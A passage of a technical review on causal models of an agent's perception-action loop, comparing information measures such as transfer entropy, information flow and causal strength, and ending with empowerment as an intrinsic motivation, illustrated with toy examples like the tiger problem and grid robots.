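| Sensor, β | Sₜ | Wₜ | The growl comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 |
| Memory, φ | Mₜ | Mₜ₋₁ and Sₜ | The count goes up or down by one |
| Action, π | Aₜ | Mₜ | The agent opens a door if the count is 2 or −2 |

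Their product gives the joint distribution of everything that happens up to step n:

P(w₀, s₀, m₀, a₀, …, wₙ, sₙ, mₙ, aₙ) = μ(w₀, s₀, m₀, a₀) ∏ α(wₜ | wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) β(sₜ | wₜ) φ(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, sₜ) π(aₜ | mₜ)

where μ is the distribution of the first step and the product runs from t = 1 to n. The world's table α is the transition table of a POMDP. The sensor's table β is slightly narrower than the one that Kaelbling and colleagues use, because it has no arrow from the last action. To fit the tiger problem into this form, one has to make "a door has just opened" part of the world state, so that the sensor can return a fair coin toss in that case. This doubles the number of world states from two to four.

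Ay and Zahedi assign the memory and action mechanisms to the agent, which can change them by learning. The world and sensor mechanisms are extrinsic and include the agent's own body, so a robot's wheels and camera count as part of the world. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, make the division explicit. An action is the signal that the robot sends to its motors, and a sensor value is the signal that arrives from its sensors. Wheel slip is therefore part of the world mechanism α, and camera noise is part of the sensor mechanism β. This boundary between agent and world is an assumption of the network.

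An intervention on an action, do(aₜ), deletes π for that step and leaves the other factors unchanged. A POMDP without a rule for the agent has no π to delete, so "the probability of the next state given the action" can only mean the effect of the action. Once π is in the network, the phrase can also mean the probability an observer would assign to the next state after seeing the agent act, as in the example of the flipped bit.

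### Which variables are independent

Once we know a variable's direct causes, learning about any other variable that it does not affect does not help predict it. So given Mₜ, the action Aₜ is independent of the world state, the sensor value and the entire past. For example, if an observer knows that the tiger agent's count is 2, learning where the tiger is does not help predict the agent's next action. The tiger's position helps only when the observer does not know the count, because the position influences the count through the growls.

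For predicting the next world state, Wₜ and Aₜ together make the rest of the past irrelevant. The world state alone does not, even though the world obeys the Markov assumption in the sense of a POMDP. Suppose the tiger agent has just listened. If its action before that was to open a door, it has heard only one growl since, so it will certainly listen again, and the tiger will stay where it is. If it listened both times, it may be about to open a door, after which the tiger may be on the other side. The present world state is the same in both cases, but the earlier one helps predict the next. The influence of the past reaches the future through the agent's memory, along the path

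Wₜ₋₁ → Sₜ₋₁ → Mₜ₋₁ → Mₜ → Aₜ → Wₜ₊₁.

Someone who knows both Wₜ and Mₜ needs nothing else from the past to predict later steps, since every path from earlier steps to later ones passes through one of these two nodes.

Given the complete record of what the agent sensed and did, its memory also carries no additional information about the world, provided the initial states of world and memory were independent. Each sensor node has one arrow in, from the world, and one arrow out, to memory. Each action node has one arrow in, from memory, and one arrow out, to the world. Every path between a world node and a memory node therefore passes through a sensor or action node in the middle of a chain, and conditioning on all sensor values and actions blocks every such path.

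The belief update needs only sensor values and actions because, in the graph, the agent chooses its actions using only its own past readings and actions, apart from random choices and an initial memory that are independent of the world. This condition would fail if an arrow ran directly from the world to the action, for example if a human operator who could see the whole room sometimes took over a robot's controls.

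### Observers, timers and reflexes

Deleting an arrow from the graph means that a mechanism no longer depends on one of its inputs. Ay and Zahedi obtain three simpler kinds of agent this way.

| Agent | Arrows deleted | Remaining mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive observer | From action to world and from memory to action | The next world state depends only on the last one | A weather station |
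| Open-loop controller | From world to sensor and from sensor to memory | The next memory state depends only on the last one | A sprinkler on a timer |
| Reactive agent | From memory to the next memory | The memory state depends only on the current reading | A door that opens when someone approaches |

For a passive observer, influence runs only from the world to the agent, so the world states form a Markov chain on their own. If the observer's memory is initially independent of the world, any information it later contains about the world must have come through the sensor.

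In an open-loop controller, memory can carry information about the world even without sensor input, because Mₜ₋₁ is a common cause of the next memory state and, through the action, the next world state. For example, if the one bit of memory in the alternating agent of Singh and colleagues starts out random, then after one move that bit and the world state share a full bit of mutual information, because the last action determines the state. Touchette and Lloyd define open-loop control by the condition I(W; C) = 0. This definition works for a single action, but under repeated control this agent would no longer count as open-loop from its second move onward.

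A reactive agent has no memory to carry earlier world states into later actions. One can merge its memory and action mechanisms into a single rule π(aₜ | sₜ), and the world states again form a Markov chain, with

P(wₜ₊₁ | wₜ) = ∑ β(sₜ | wₜ) π(aₜ | sₜ) α(wₜ₊₁ | wₜ, aₜ), summed over sₜ and aₜ.

From the outside, such an agent has the same effect as a change in the world's transition table. If the robot in the corridor tries east with probability 3/4 and west otherwise, it moves east with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 wherever no wall blocks it. Someone who recorded only the robot's positions could not distinguish it from one that always tries east but succeeds only 70% of the time.

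### Does the memory record the action?

In Ay and Zahedi's graph, no arrow runs from an action to the next memory state. Biehl and colleagues add one, so that the memory mechanism becomes φ(mₜ | mₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ₋₁). They compare it to an efference copy, the neuroscientists' term for a copy of a motor command that the brain keeps for its own use. (The first equation in their paper, as printed, omits the previous memory state from this mechanism, but their text includes it. They also number the steps differently, so that the sensor value of one step affects the memory state of the next.)

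The additional arrow matters only if the agent's actions are random given its memory. If the action is a function of memory, A = f(M), then Mₜ₋₁ already determines Aₜ₋₁, so the memory update does not need the action as a separate input. The tiger agent, for example, opens a door exactly when its count is 2 or −2, so it can reset the count without a record of having opened a door. The update rule M′ = U(M, A, S′) for agent states includes the last action for convenience, but a deterministic agent does not need it.

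Now suppose the robot in the corridor tosses a coin to decide whether to try moving east or west. As before, it starts in one of the three plain cells, makes one move and does not see the goal. The conclusions it can draw depend on whether it remembers the result of the toss.

| What the robot remembers | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 4 | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It tried east | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.37 bits |
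| It tried west | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.57 bits |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 bits |

The first two cases are equally likely, so a robot with the additional arrow is left with 0.97 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 1.50 bits without it. The record of its own action therefore reduces its uncertainty by 0.53 bits on average. A robot without the arrow cannot make up the difference by inferring what it did, because "no goal" has the same probability, 2/3, after either attempt.

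The robot can do without the additional arrow if it tosses the coin while updating its memory and stores the result there. Its action is then a function of its memory, which afterwards holds a record of what it did. In general, any agent with the arrow behaves like some agent without it whose memory state includes the action it is about to take. The choice between the two graphs is therefore largely a choice about what to count as memory. It matters when the memory is fixed in advance, for instance because a researcher has identified it with particular cells in a brain or units in a network. One then has to find out whether a copy of the motor command reaches that memory.

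Neuroscientists disagree about whether living agents know their own past actions. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares the two possibilities in simulation, using active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both minimise a single quantity, the variational free energy. In some versions of the theory the agent knows what it has done, as it would with an efference copy, while in others it has to infer its past actions from its observations. Defenders of the second approach draw on a theory of motor control according to which humans neither have nor need explicit access to their motor signals. An agent of this kind first works out which sequence of actions best fits what it has observed so far, then decides whether to continue with it.

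In two navigation tasks, the agents that did not know their own actions did about as well as the others, despite what the paper calls a severe disadvantage. How much an agent loses must depend on the environment. In the corridor, the plain cells look alike, so the robot learns nothing about its move from the reading "no goal". If each cell had its own colour and the robot knew where it had started, the next reading would often show which way it had gone, and a record of the command would add little. These results from simple simulated grids show that an agent can sometimes manage without a copy of its motor commands, but they do not show whether animals do.

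### Deriving sensors and actions from two processes

The four-variable loop seems to require someone to decide in advance what counts as a sensor value and what counts as an action. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) start with only two processes that influence each other, a world W and a memory M. The next state of each depends on the current states of both, according to the tables P(m′ | m, w) and P(w′ | w, m). Biehl and Polani then derive the sensor values and actions from these tables.

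Two world states w and v count as the same sensor value if they have the same influence on memory:

P(m′ | m, w) = P(m′ | m, v) for all m and m′.

The sensor values divide the world states into groups, one for each value. In the same way, two memory states belong to the same action if they have the same influence on the next world state.

Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 18 degrees, turns it off above 22, and otherwise leaves it as it was. Its memory state is "on" or "off". The temperature can affect the next memory state in only three ways: by setting it to "on", setting it to "off", or leaving it unchanged. The thermostat therefore has three sensor values, however finely one measures the temperature of the room. If it also has a counter that records how many times the heating has come on, the number of memory states grows without limit, but there are still only two actions,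 because the counter has no effect on the room.

Biehl and Polani then insert the new variables into the network, so that the world acts on memory only through S and memory acts on the world only through A. Their theorem states that this leaves the joint distribution of W and M unchanged. For an explicit proof, they refer to Biehl's *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017). The theorem holds because the grouping preserves exactly the differences between world states that affect memory, so the memory mechanism gives the same probabilities whether it receives the state or only its group.

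The derived loop is a special case of the general one in which the sensor value is a function of the world state and the action is a function of memory, so all randomness is in the updates of W and M. If an agent hears the tiger correctly 85% of the time, the derived sensor value would be the tiger's true side, and the 15% error would be part of the memory update. Because the action is a function of memory, the disputed arrow from action to memory makes no difference here. The timing also differs because W and M update simultaneously, so what the agent senses at one step changes its memory at the next and affects the world only at the step after that.

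The construction can derive sensor and action variables from any two interacting processes, so the model need not include them as separate parts. Finding these variables is therefore no evidence of an agent. For example, two pendulums joined by a spring would also have sensor values and actions in this sense, if their positions and speeds were rounded to finitely many values.

### One channel for the whole agent

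Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, describe the agent by a single mechanism instead of separate ones for memory and action. At each step it takes in a sensor value and the current memory state, and produces the next action and the next memory state together. The environment is a mechanism of the same kind, which takes in an action and a world state and produces a sensor value and the next world state. With Θ for the agent and Φ for the environment, the joint distribution is

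P(m₀, a₀) P(w₀) ∏ Φ(sₜ, wₜ₊₁ | aₜ, wₜ) Θ(aₜ₊₁, mₜ₊₁ | sₜ, mₜ)

with the product running over all steps from t = 0. (They write z for the world state.) In this form the agent acts first and senses the result afterwards. The tiger problem fits without additional world states, because the sensor value may depend directly on the action.

Since Θ produces the action and the new memory state together, the two can be related in any way. For example, an agent can toss a coin, act on the result and store it in a single operation, with no arrow between the action and the new memory state in either direction. A Bayesian network cannot show this directly, because it has a separate table for each variable, and without an arrow or a further common cause the two would be independent given sₜ and mₜ. Fiderer and colleagues therefore add auxiliary nodes to their network to represent the joint output of each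 mechanism. One can also translate the agent into Ay and Zahedi's form by treating the action and memory state together as a larger memory. For an agent with two memory states and three possible actions, this larger memory could have six states.

The difference in size matters because they want to find the greatest rate at which an agent can extract useful energy from its environment. They treat the agent as a physical device that receives a symbol, the sensor value, and overwrites it with another, the action. The laws of thermodynamics limit the work such a device can gain or must supply, and the limit depends on all its inputs and outputs. With separate steps for memory and action, they would have to account for the energy of an intermediate stage that the real device might not have.

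Fiderer and colleagues also need averages over an unlimited future, but these averages might not exist for an arbitrary process. They prove that memory, action, sensor value and world state together form a Markov chain with a fixed, finite set of states. The probabilities in any such chain eventually settle into constant values or a repeating cycle, so the average work per step converges.

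## Measuring how much information flows through the loop

The graph of the loop shows which variables can affect which, but not how strongly. The arrows are the same whether an agent's memory depends heavily on its sensor or hardly at all. To measure influence in bits, researchers first adapted mutual information to account for the order of events, and later replaced its observed probabilities with interventional ones. There are now several measures of each kind, and they can give different results even on networks of four nodes.

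### Direction from the order of events

Massey (1990), in *Causality, Feedback and Directed Information*, studied communication channels with feedback, where the sender learns what arrived and can use it to choose the next input. An agent in the loop is in the same position. Let Aᵗ stand for all actions up to step t and Sᵗ for all readings, with each action coming just before the reading of the same step. The directed information from actions to readings is

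I(Aⁿ → Sⁿ) = ∑ I(Aᵗ; Sₜ | Sᵗ⁻¹), summed over t = 1, …, n

Each term measures how much the actions so far reduce uncertainty about the current reading once the earlier readings are known. The term for a reading excludes later actions, which the mutual information between the two complete sequences includes.

Suppose a robot's sensor is broken and returns fair coin tosses, and the robot repeats each reading as its next action. Over 100 steps, the two sequences share 99 bits, because every reading except the last reappears as an action. The directed information from actions to readings is 0, and all 99 bits run from readings to actions. Mutual information always splits in this way:

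I(Aⁿ; Sⁿ) = I(Aⁿ → Sⁿ) + I(Sⁿ⁻¹ → Aⁿ)

*Directed Information* (2026) relates the second term to Pearl's interventions. It compares the distribution of readings for someone who observes the actions with the distribution for someone who sets them. The measure of the difference is the relative entropy,

D(P‖Q) = ∑ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

which is 0 only if P and Q are the same. On average, this difference equals the feedback term I(Sⁿ⁻¹ → Aⁿ). In the example, an observer who sees the robot's actions can name 99 of the readings, while someone who forces the actions learns nothing about the coin tosses. The result requires that actions and readings have no hidden common cause, much as the belief update does.

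Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, started from a different problem. A researcher records two processes X and Y and wants to know which one drives the other. The transfer entropy from Y to X is

T(Y → X) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xᵗ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xᵗ, Yᵗ) = I(Xₜ₊₁; Yᵗ | Xᵗ)

Transfer entropy from Y to X is how much the past of Y improves a prediction of X that already uses the past of X. Conditioning on the past of X is meant to remove what the two processes share only because of their common history. Economists have used the same idea since the 1960s as Granger causality, which measures the improvement by how much the error of a linear prediction falls. Transfer entropy also covers nonlinear relations. Directed information, unlike transfer entropy, adds up all the steps and includes influence within a step.

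Both measures still quantify prediction. Ay and Polani show the consequence with two cells, one starting at 0 and the other at 1. If each cell copies the other at every step, both alternate between 0 and 1. Each cell's own past then predicts its next state perfectly, so the transfer entropy is 0 in both directions, although each cell completely determines the other's next state. If each cell instead inverts its own state and ignores the other, the recorded sequences are the same and the transfer entropy is again 0. The copying cells are a counterexample to the claim in *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025), a review, that transfer entropy is positive whenever one process is causal to another.

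### Information flow from interventions

Hydrologists trace the course of a river by adding a dye that does not occur in it naturally and looking for the dye downstream. Ay and Polani begin with this comparison. The counterpart of the dye is random noise, independent of everything else in the system, which a researcher injects at one node and looks for at another. But quantities of water add up and quantities of information do not, so a small dose of noise would not show how much information flows in the undisturbed system. Ay and Polani therefore calculate the flow from the causal network. The information flow from X to Y, with Z held by intervention, is

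I(X → Y | do(Z)) = ∑ P(z) P(x | do(z)) P(y | do(x, z)) log₂ [ P(y | do(x, z)) / Q(y | z) ]

where the sum runs over x, y and z, and

Q(y | z) = ∑ P(x′ | do(z)) P(y | do(x′, z)), summed over x′.

This is the formula for conditional mutual information with interventional probabilities in place of the observed conditional ones. Q(y | z) is the distribution of Y when X varies as it normally would under do(z). If setting X to different values makes no difference to Y, the fraction is always 1 and the flow is 0. Without Z, the formula gives the total effect of X on Y. Ay and Polani prove that a positive flow requires a directed path from X to Y that avoids Z. For example, two hearings of the tiger share 0.18 bits, but the flow between them is 0.

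Their main example has four nodes, a source (W), two copies of it (X and Y) and a node that combines the copies (Z). In terms of the loop, suppose the world state W is a fair coin toss that two sensors, S₁ and S₂, copy without error. The action A is an alarm that sounds if the readings differ (a logical XOR). The readings always match, so the alarm never sounds. The conditional mutual information I(W; A | S₂) is 0 because there is no uncertainty about the alarm to remove.

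To find the flow from W to A with S₂ held fixed, we first set S₂ to 0. W is still 0 or 1 with equal probability and S₁ still copies it, so the alarm sounds exactly when W = 1. The outcome has probability 1 given W, compared with 1/2 averaged over W, so the logarithm is log₂ 2 = 1. The logarithm is also 1 when S₂ is set to 1, so the flow is 1 bit.

If S₂ is not held fixed, the flow from W to A is 0, because changing the world changes both readings together. Holding S₂ fixed raises the flow to 1 bit, even though S₂ lies on one of the two paths from W to A. Information flow differs in this way from water in a river, where damming one branch never increases the amount that reaches the sea.

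A second example uses the same graph with a different rule for the last node. Suppose an agent copies its first sensor, so that A = S₁. Another agent also copies S₁ when the readings agree, but tosses a coin when they differ. As long as both sensors work, the two agents behave identically and the joint distribution of all four variables is the same. The flow from S₁ to A with S₂ held is 1 bit for the first agent. For the second, suppose S₂ is held at 0. The action is then 0 for certain if S₁ = 0 and a coin toss if S₁ = 1, so overall it is 0 with probability 3/4. The flow is

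H(0.25) − ½ × 1 ≈ 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits.

A researcher could not detect this difference from a record of the undisturbed agents, however long, and would have to cover one of the sensors or know how the agents work. The same is true of the two cells, for which the information flow is 1 bit if they copy each other and 0 if each inverts its own state.

### Transfer entropy in the loop

The cells have no noise, which might make them a special case, so Ay and Zahedi gradually vary the strength of the coupling between two processes. X and Y each take the value +1 or −1, and only Y influences the next values. At each step, X and Y independently take the opposite of Y's last value with probability r, and otherwise take the same value. (Ay and Zahedi use a parameter β, where r = 1/(1 + e^(−2β)).) When r = 0.5, both are coin tosses, and when r = 1, Y determines X completely. The information flow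 from Y to the next value of X is 1 − H(r).

| Reliability r | Information flow (bits) | Upper bound on transfer entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The last column conditions only on the latest value of X, which gives an upper bound on the transfer entropy here. For weak coupling, the two measures nearly agree. As the coupling becomes stronger, X and Y become almost identical, since both follow Y's previous value. Y's past can then be inferred from X's past, so it adds less and less to the prediction of X. At r = 1, the causal influence is greatest, but the bound is 0, so the transfer entropy is also 0. Ay and Zahedi point out that something similar happens in every deterministic network of this kind, because each node's next value can eventually be predicted from its own past.

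Transfer entropy can also be positive without any causal influence. A passive observer's memory cannot affect the world or the sensor, so the transfer entropy from memory to world is 0. But the transfer entropy from memory to sensor can be positive if the record begins after the observer has started to learn, because the memory then retains information about the world from earlier readings that are missing from the record.

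Suppose an agent that can only listen hears the tiger growl three times, and a researcher starts recording at the second growl. The agent's count after two growls also reflects the first one, which the researcher missed. Given the second growl, the count provides about 0.07 bits of information about the third, and this is the transfer entropy from the count to the growls. The count doesn't affect the third growl but helps predict it, because both depend on where the tiger is. If the record had included the first growl, the transfer entropy would be 0.

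Researchers usually condition on a fixed number k of past values, as *The problem of infinite information flow* (2025) does in its definition, so the first growl could drop out of the calculation even if someone had recorded it. Ay and Zahedi describe a similar case, in which an agent senses nothing but the transfer entropy from the world to its actions can still be positive. For example, puddles from an earlier watering can help an observer guess which program a sprinkler's timer is on. The information flow is 0 in both cases, because intervening on the supposed cause would not change the supposed effect.

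### The strength of a single arrow

*Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) objects to transfer entropy, directed information and Ay and Polani's information flow. It proposes five postulates that a measure of the strength of an arrow, or a set of arrows, should satisfy in a causal graph with no hidden common causes.

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P0, causal Markov condition | If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without them still implies only independences that hold |
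| P1, mutual information | If the whole graph is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X; Y) |
| P2, locality | The strength of X → Y depends only on Y's mechanism and the joint distribution of Y's direct causes |
| P3, lower bound | The strength of X → Y is at least I(X; Y \| the other direct causes of Y) |
| P4, heredity | If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset |

Their objection to information flow uses another XOR example. Suppose the alarm again compares two sensors, but the second sensor copies the first, with an error rate of 1%, instead of reading the world. If someone sets S₂ and leaves S₁ alone, the alarm is equally likely to be on or off whatever value they choose, because S₁ is a fair coin toss. The flow from S₂ to A is therefore 0. This violates P0, because the alarm still depends on S₂ once S₁ is known, so the arrow cannot be removed.

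Holding S₁ fixed as well creates a different problem, because the flow then depends on which of S₁ and S₂ copies the other. When S₂ copies S₁, it varies only through its copying errors, so the flow is H(0.01), or 0.08 bits, and it vanishes as the copying becomes perfect. If S₁ copied S₂ instead, S₂ would remain a fair coin toss and the flow would be 1 bit. Locality requires the same flow in both cases, because the alarm works in the same way and its two inputs have the same joint distribution.

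Janzing and colleagues propose to intervene on the arrow instead of the node. They imagine each arrow as a wire, cut it, and feed the open end with random values of X drawn with their usual frequencies. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut. For an arrow from X to Y, where Z stands for the other direct causes of Y, this is

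C(X → Y) = ∑ P(x, y, z) log₂ [ P(y | x, z) / ∑ P(x′) P(y | x′, z) ]

with the inner sum over x′. They illustrate the operation with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also request it more often. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who asked for them.

For the alarm, cutting the wire from S₂ makes the output a coin toss, so the strength is 1 bit whichever way the copying goes. The measure satisfies all five postulates. It equals the conditional mutual information when the causes of Y are independent of one another, and is at least as large otherwise.

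Janzing and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat unfair to transfer entropy, since no record can distinguish copying cells from inverting cells. They therefore let each cell copy the other with an error rate ε. The errors make it possible to tell from the data which cell copies which, but the transfer entropy is still only H(2ε(1 − ε)) − H(ε), while the strength of the arrow is 1 − H(ε). With ε = 0.01, these are about 0.06 and 0.92 bits.

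Janzing and colleagues' own measure also has odd properties. Suppose a bit travels along three wires to a receiver that takes a majority vote. Each wire on its own has zero strength, because the other two outvote any error, but all three together have a strength of 1 bit. If one node sends a single fair bit to ten others, its arrows have a total strength of 10 bits. The measure therefore describes how much a cut would change the joint distribution, not how much content passes through the graph. Janzing and colleagues do not claim that measures violating their postulates are inappropriate, since the right choice may depend on the purpose.

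One such choice is how much weight to give each value of the cause. Suppose a robot has four commands, one that makes it jump and three that leave it standing, and it jumps at one step in ten. Weighted by actual use, the command carries H(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits about the movement. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) instead builds on effective information, which is calculated by intervening with all values equally likely. This gives H(0.25) ≈ 0.81 bits. The result depends only on the mechanism and on how the commands are listed, and merging the three idle commands into one would raise it to 1 bit. The channel capacity is 1 bit with either list, and empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Janzing and colleagues prefer actual frequencies because they want to measure factual rather than potential influence,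 and because there is little data on rare inputs.

### Flow without intervention

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2021) returned to ordinary conditional probabilities but changed what one conditions on. In the earlier example, the agent copies S₁, and S₂ always agrees with S₁. S₂ therefore predicts the action perfectly under P(a | s₂), and Ay calls this apparent channel from S₂ to A a ghost channel. Once S₂ is known, S₁ adds no information about A, so I(S₁; A | S₂) = 0 even though S₁ alone determines the action.

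His remedy is to put two values of S₂ in the same group if the mechanism treats them alike for every value of S₁, and to condition only on the group. In this case the agent ignores S₂, so both its values fall into one group, and knowing the group tells nothing about the action. The flow from S₂ becomes 0 and the flow from S₁ becomes 1 bit. Biehl and Polani group world states in much the same way to derive an agent's sensor values. The new quantities obey a chain rule,

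I(S₁, S₂; A) = I(S₂ → A) + I(S₁ → A | S₂)

so they divide the mutual information between the causes and their effect without changing its total. In general, Ay and Polani's flow does not add up like this.

The table applies four measures to the influence of S₁ on A, when both sensors copy the same fair coin toss.

| Agent's rule | Conditional mutual information | Ay and Polani | Janzing and colleagues | Ay |
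|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound an alarm if the readings differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy S₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy S₁ if the readings agree, otherwise toss a coin | 0 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Copy S₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three agents are indistinguishable in normal operation. The revised measure still gives the second agent a different value from the other two, because the grouping depends on what the mechanism would do with readings that never occur together. Computing the measure therefore requires knowledge of the mechanism, although it does not require disturbing the system. The alarm example shows the drawback of the chain rule. An alarm that never sounds has no mutual information with anything, and the measure divides up mutual information, so its value is 0. Ay and Polani had used this same example to argue for interventions.

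Ay lists other limits. Suppose a node copies the first of two inputs that always agree. If it sometimes copies the second instead, however rarely, the flow from the second input jumps from 0 to its full mutual information with the output. With three or more inputs, the groups must be adjusted further to satisfy the chain rule, by making them either finer or coarser. If the output is the sum of several real numbers, the finer groups give the usual mutual information for each input, while the coarser ones give 0 for any incomplete set of inputs. The theory also covers only networks with a single output, so it does not yet apply to a whole perception-action loop.

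### When the intervention changes the system

Ay was also responding to a concern that he and Zahedi had raised in 2014. Measuring the flow from an agent's memory to its sensor requires setting the memory from outside. This generally disturbs the agent, so it is unclear how well the result describes the agent's normal functioning.

In the tiger problem, opening the right-hand door at a count of 2 normally earns 6.68 on average. If a researcher sets the count to 2 at random moments, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, and the same action loses 45 on average. The intervention correctly isolates the count's effects, but it does this by removing the connection with the tiger that made the count useful. An information flow calculated this way therefore describes an agent whose memory no longer reflects its world.

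Ay and Zahedi consider a virtual intervention, in which the agent uses its observations to predict the effects of setting its memory. This avoids physically disturbing the system. But the probabilities in the formula are still those of the disturbed agent, and Ay and Zahedi leave open whether the method solves the problem.

Many researchers can only observe the systems they study. *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026) uses transfer entropy on brain scans because intervention is often infeasible there, and so defines causality as an improvement in prediction. That definition is consistent, but a doctor cannot use it to predict how stimulating one region would affect another. *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (2025) warns against reading transfer entropy or Granger causality as a direct picture of physical mechanisms, because neither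 can reflect causes missing from the data. *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) also classifies two variants of transfer entropy as measures of interaction that assume no causal structure.

*Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) compared transfer entropy with the results of interventions, setting one variable of a model system and following the other over time. In one example, the two approaches gave qualitatively the same answer. In another, transfer entropy again indicated a one-way link from X to Y, but setting X affected Y only over much shorter times than the transfer entropy suggested. Over longer times, a hidden variable drove both. The paper concludes that one-way transfer entropy is necessary but not sufficient for a causal link. It cannot be necessary in every system, however, because Ay and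 Zahedi's processes have a perfect causal link and zero transfer entropy.

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) uses interventions to measure how reliably a signal crosses the boundary of a living system or an agent. It claims that successful regulation requires an informative pathway if the challenges are unpredictable, if they call for different responses, and if they cannot affect the output by another route. A heater in a room that always loses heat at the same rate needs no such pathway, because it could run at a fixed setting without a sensor.

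In *Information transfer and causality in the sensorimotor loop*, Thorniley (2015) doubts that any single measure of causal strength will work everywhere. After experiments with simulated and real robots, he recommends using information measures to test whether a causal relation exists, rather than to measure its strength. Even these tests can give misleading results when applied one link at a time. He describes cases of "hidden" transfer, where an influence passes along a chain of variables but is easier to detect between the two ends than at the nodes in the middle.

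## Information as something an agent seeks

Since at least the mid-1990s, researchers have used measures of information as goals for agents, as well as to describe them. The agent calculates such a measure on its own perception-action loop and chooses the actions that increase it, so nobody has to write a reward function for each task. Researchers call these objectives intrinsic motivations, a term from psychology for doing something for its own sake. The objectives differ in which nodes of the graph they connect and in whether they depend on what the agent does or what it could do.

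### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to a later sensor value. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes without having a bottle to open, because the corkscrew adds to what they could do. For n actions, starting from world state w, empowerment is

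E(w) = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ | w), over all probability distributions of the action sequence

The maximum covers every possible distribution of actions, whatever rule π the agent actually follows, so the calculation treats the actions as interventions.

Observed behaviour would give the wrong answer for two reasons. A person who stays all day in an unlocked room behaves like a prisoner in a locked one. In both cases the actions do not vary, so they share 0 bits of information with anything, but only the first person could leave. Observed actions also depend on the world through the agent's memory, so part of their correlation with later sensor readings may reflect what the agent knew, as with the controller that flips a bit only when its sensor reads 1.

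An agent that seeks empowerment uses the maximising distribution only to rate states. It then heads for the state with the highest rating instead of acting according to that distribution.

In a world without chance, the action sequence determines the final reading. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on an open grid senses its own position and has five moves, which are one step north, east, south or west, and staying put. In n steps it can reach every cell at most n steps away, which is 1 + 4(1 + 2 + … + n) cells, so its empowerment is

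log₂(2n² + 2n + 1) bits.

This gives 2.32 bits for one step and 5.93 bits for five. There are 3,125 sequences of five moves, but they end in only 61 different cells.

Walls reduce the number of cells an agent can reach. In the 10 × 10 maze that Klyubin and colleagues used, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation looks only five steps ahead. Salge and colleagues caution that this link between local and global properties cannot hold in general, because the world may be different just beyond the agent's horizon.

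Empowerment depends on sensors as much as on actions. In another of these grid worlds, a box stands in the centre.

| Box | Robot senses the box | Effect on empowerment near the box |
|---|---|---|
| Movable | Yes | Higher, because routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places |
| Movable | No | None, as if there were no box |
| Fixed | Yes or no | Lower, because the box blocks the way |

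A long horizon n can also make empowerment useless for choosing actions. With 100 steps, a robot could reach all 100 cells of the maze from any starting cell, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits everywhere and would give it no reason to move. Similarly, if a sensor records all the robot's past actions, every action sequence produces a different reading, and empowerment is n log₂ 5 bits even in a locked cell. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since an all-powerful and all-knowing agent has no reason to prefer one state to another.

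When actions have uncertain effects, counting readings is not enough to find the capacity, and the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with all action sequences equally likely. For each sequence, it calculates the relative entropy d between the distribution of readings that sequence produces and the average distribution over all sequences. It then multiplies the sequence's probability by 2ᵈ, rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and repeats. Sequences with distinctive effects become more probable, and the mutual information between sequences and readings converges to the capacity. The number of sequences grows exponentially with n, which limits the exact method to short horizons.

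Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution may have produced organisms that behave as if they maximised empowerment when they have no more specific goal. They present this as a hypothesis that their simulations do not prove. They also argue against using empowerment in machines for tasks whose goal lies in a state with few options. For example, a robot that maximised empowerment would stay away from a charger in a narrow corner, even when it had to plug itself in.

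### Empowerment and what the agent remembers

The formula for E(w) assumes that the agent knows the state of the world. In a partially observable environment, the agent can calculate only with the information its memory holds about that state, and the result may be much lower.

Suppose two buttons control a lamp that an agent can see. One turns it on and the other turns it off, but the wiring is hidden and both arrangements are equally likely. Empowerment is 1 bit if the agent knows the wiring and 0 bits if it knows nothing about it, because each button then turns the lamp on with probability 0.5. If the agent remembers a hint that is right 85% of the time, the buttons become a binary symmetric channel with an error rate of 0.15, and empowerment is 1 − H(0.15) ≈ 0.39 bits.

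Salge and colleagues state the general rule. If K is what the agent can tell about its situation from memory and sensors, then

E(no knowledge) ≤ E(K) ≤ E(full knowledge of the state)

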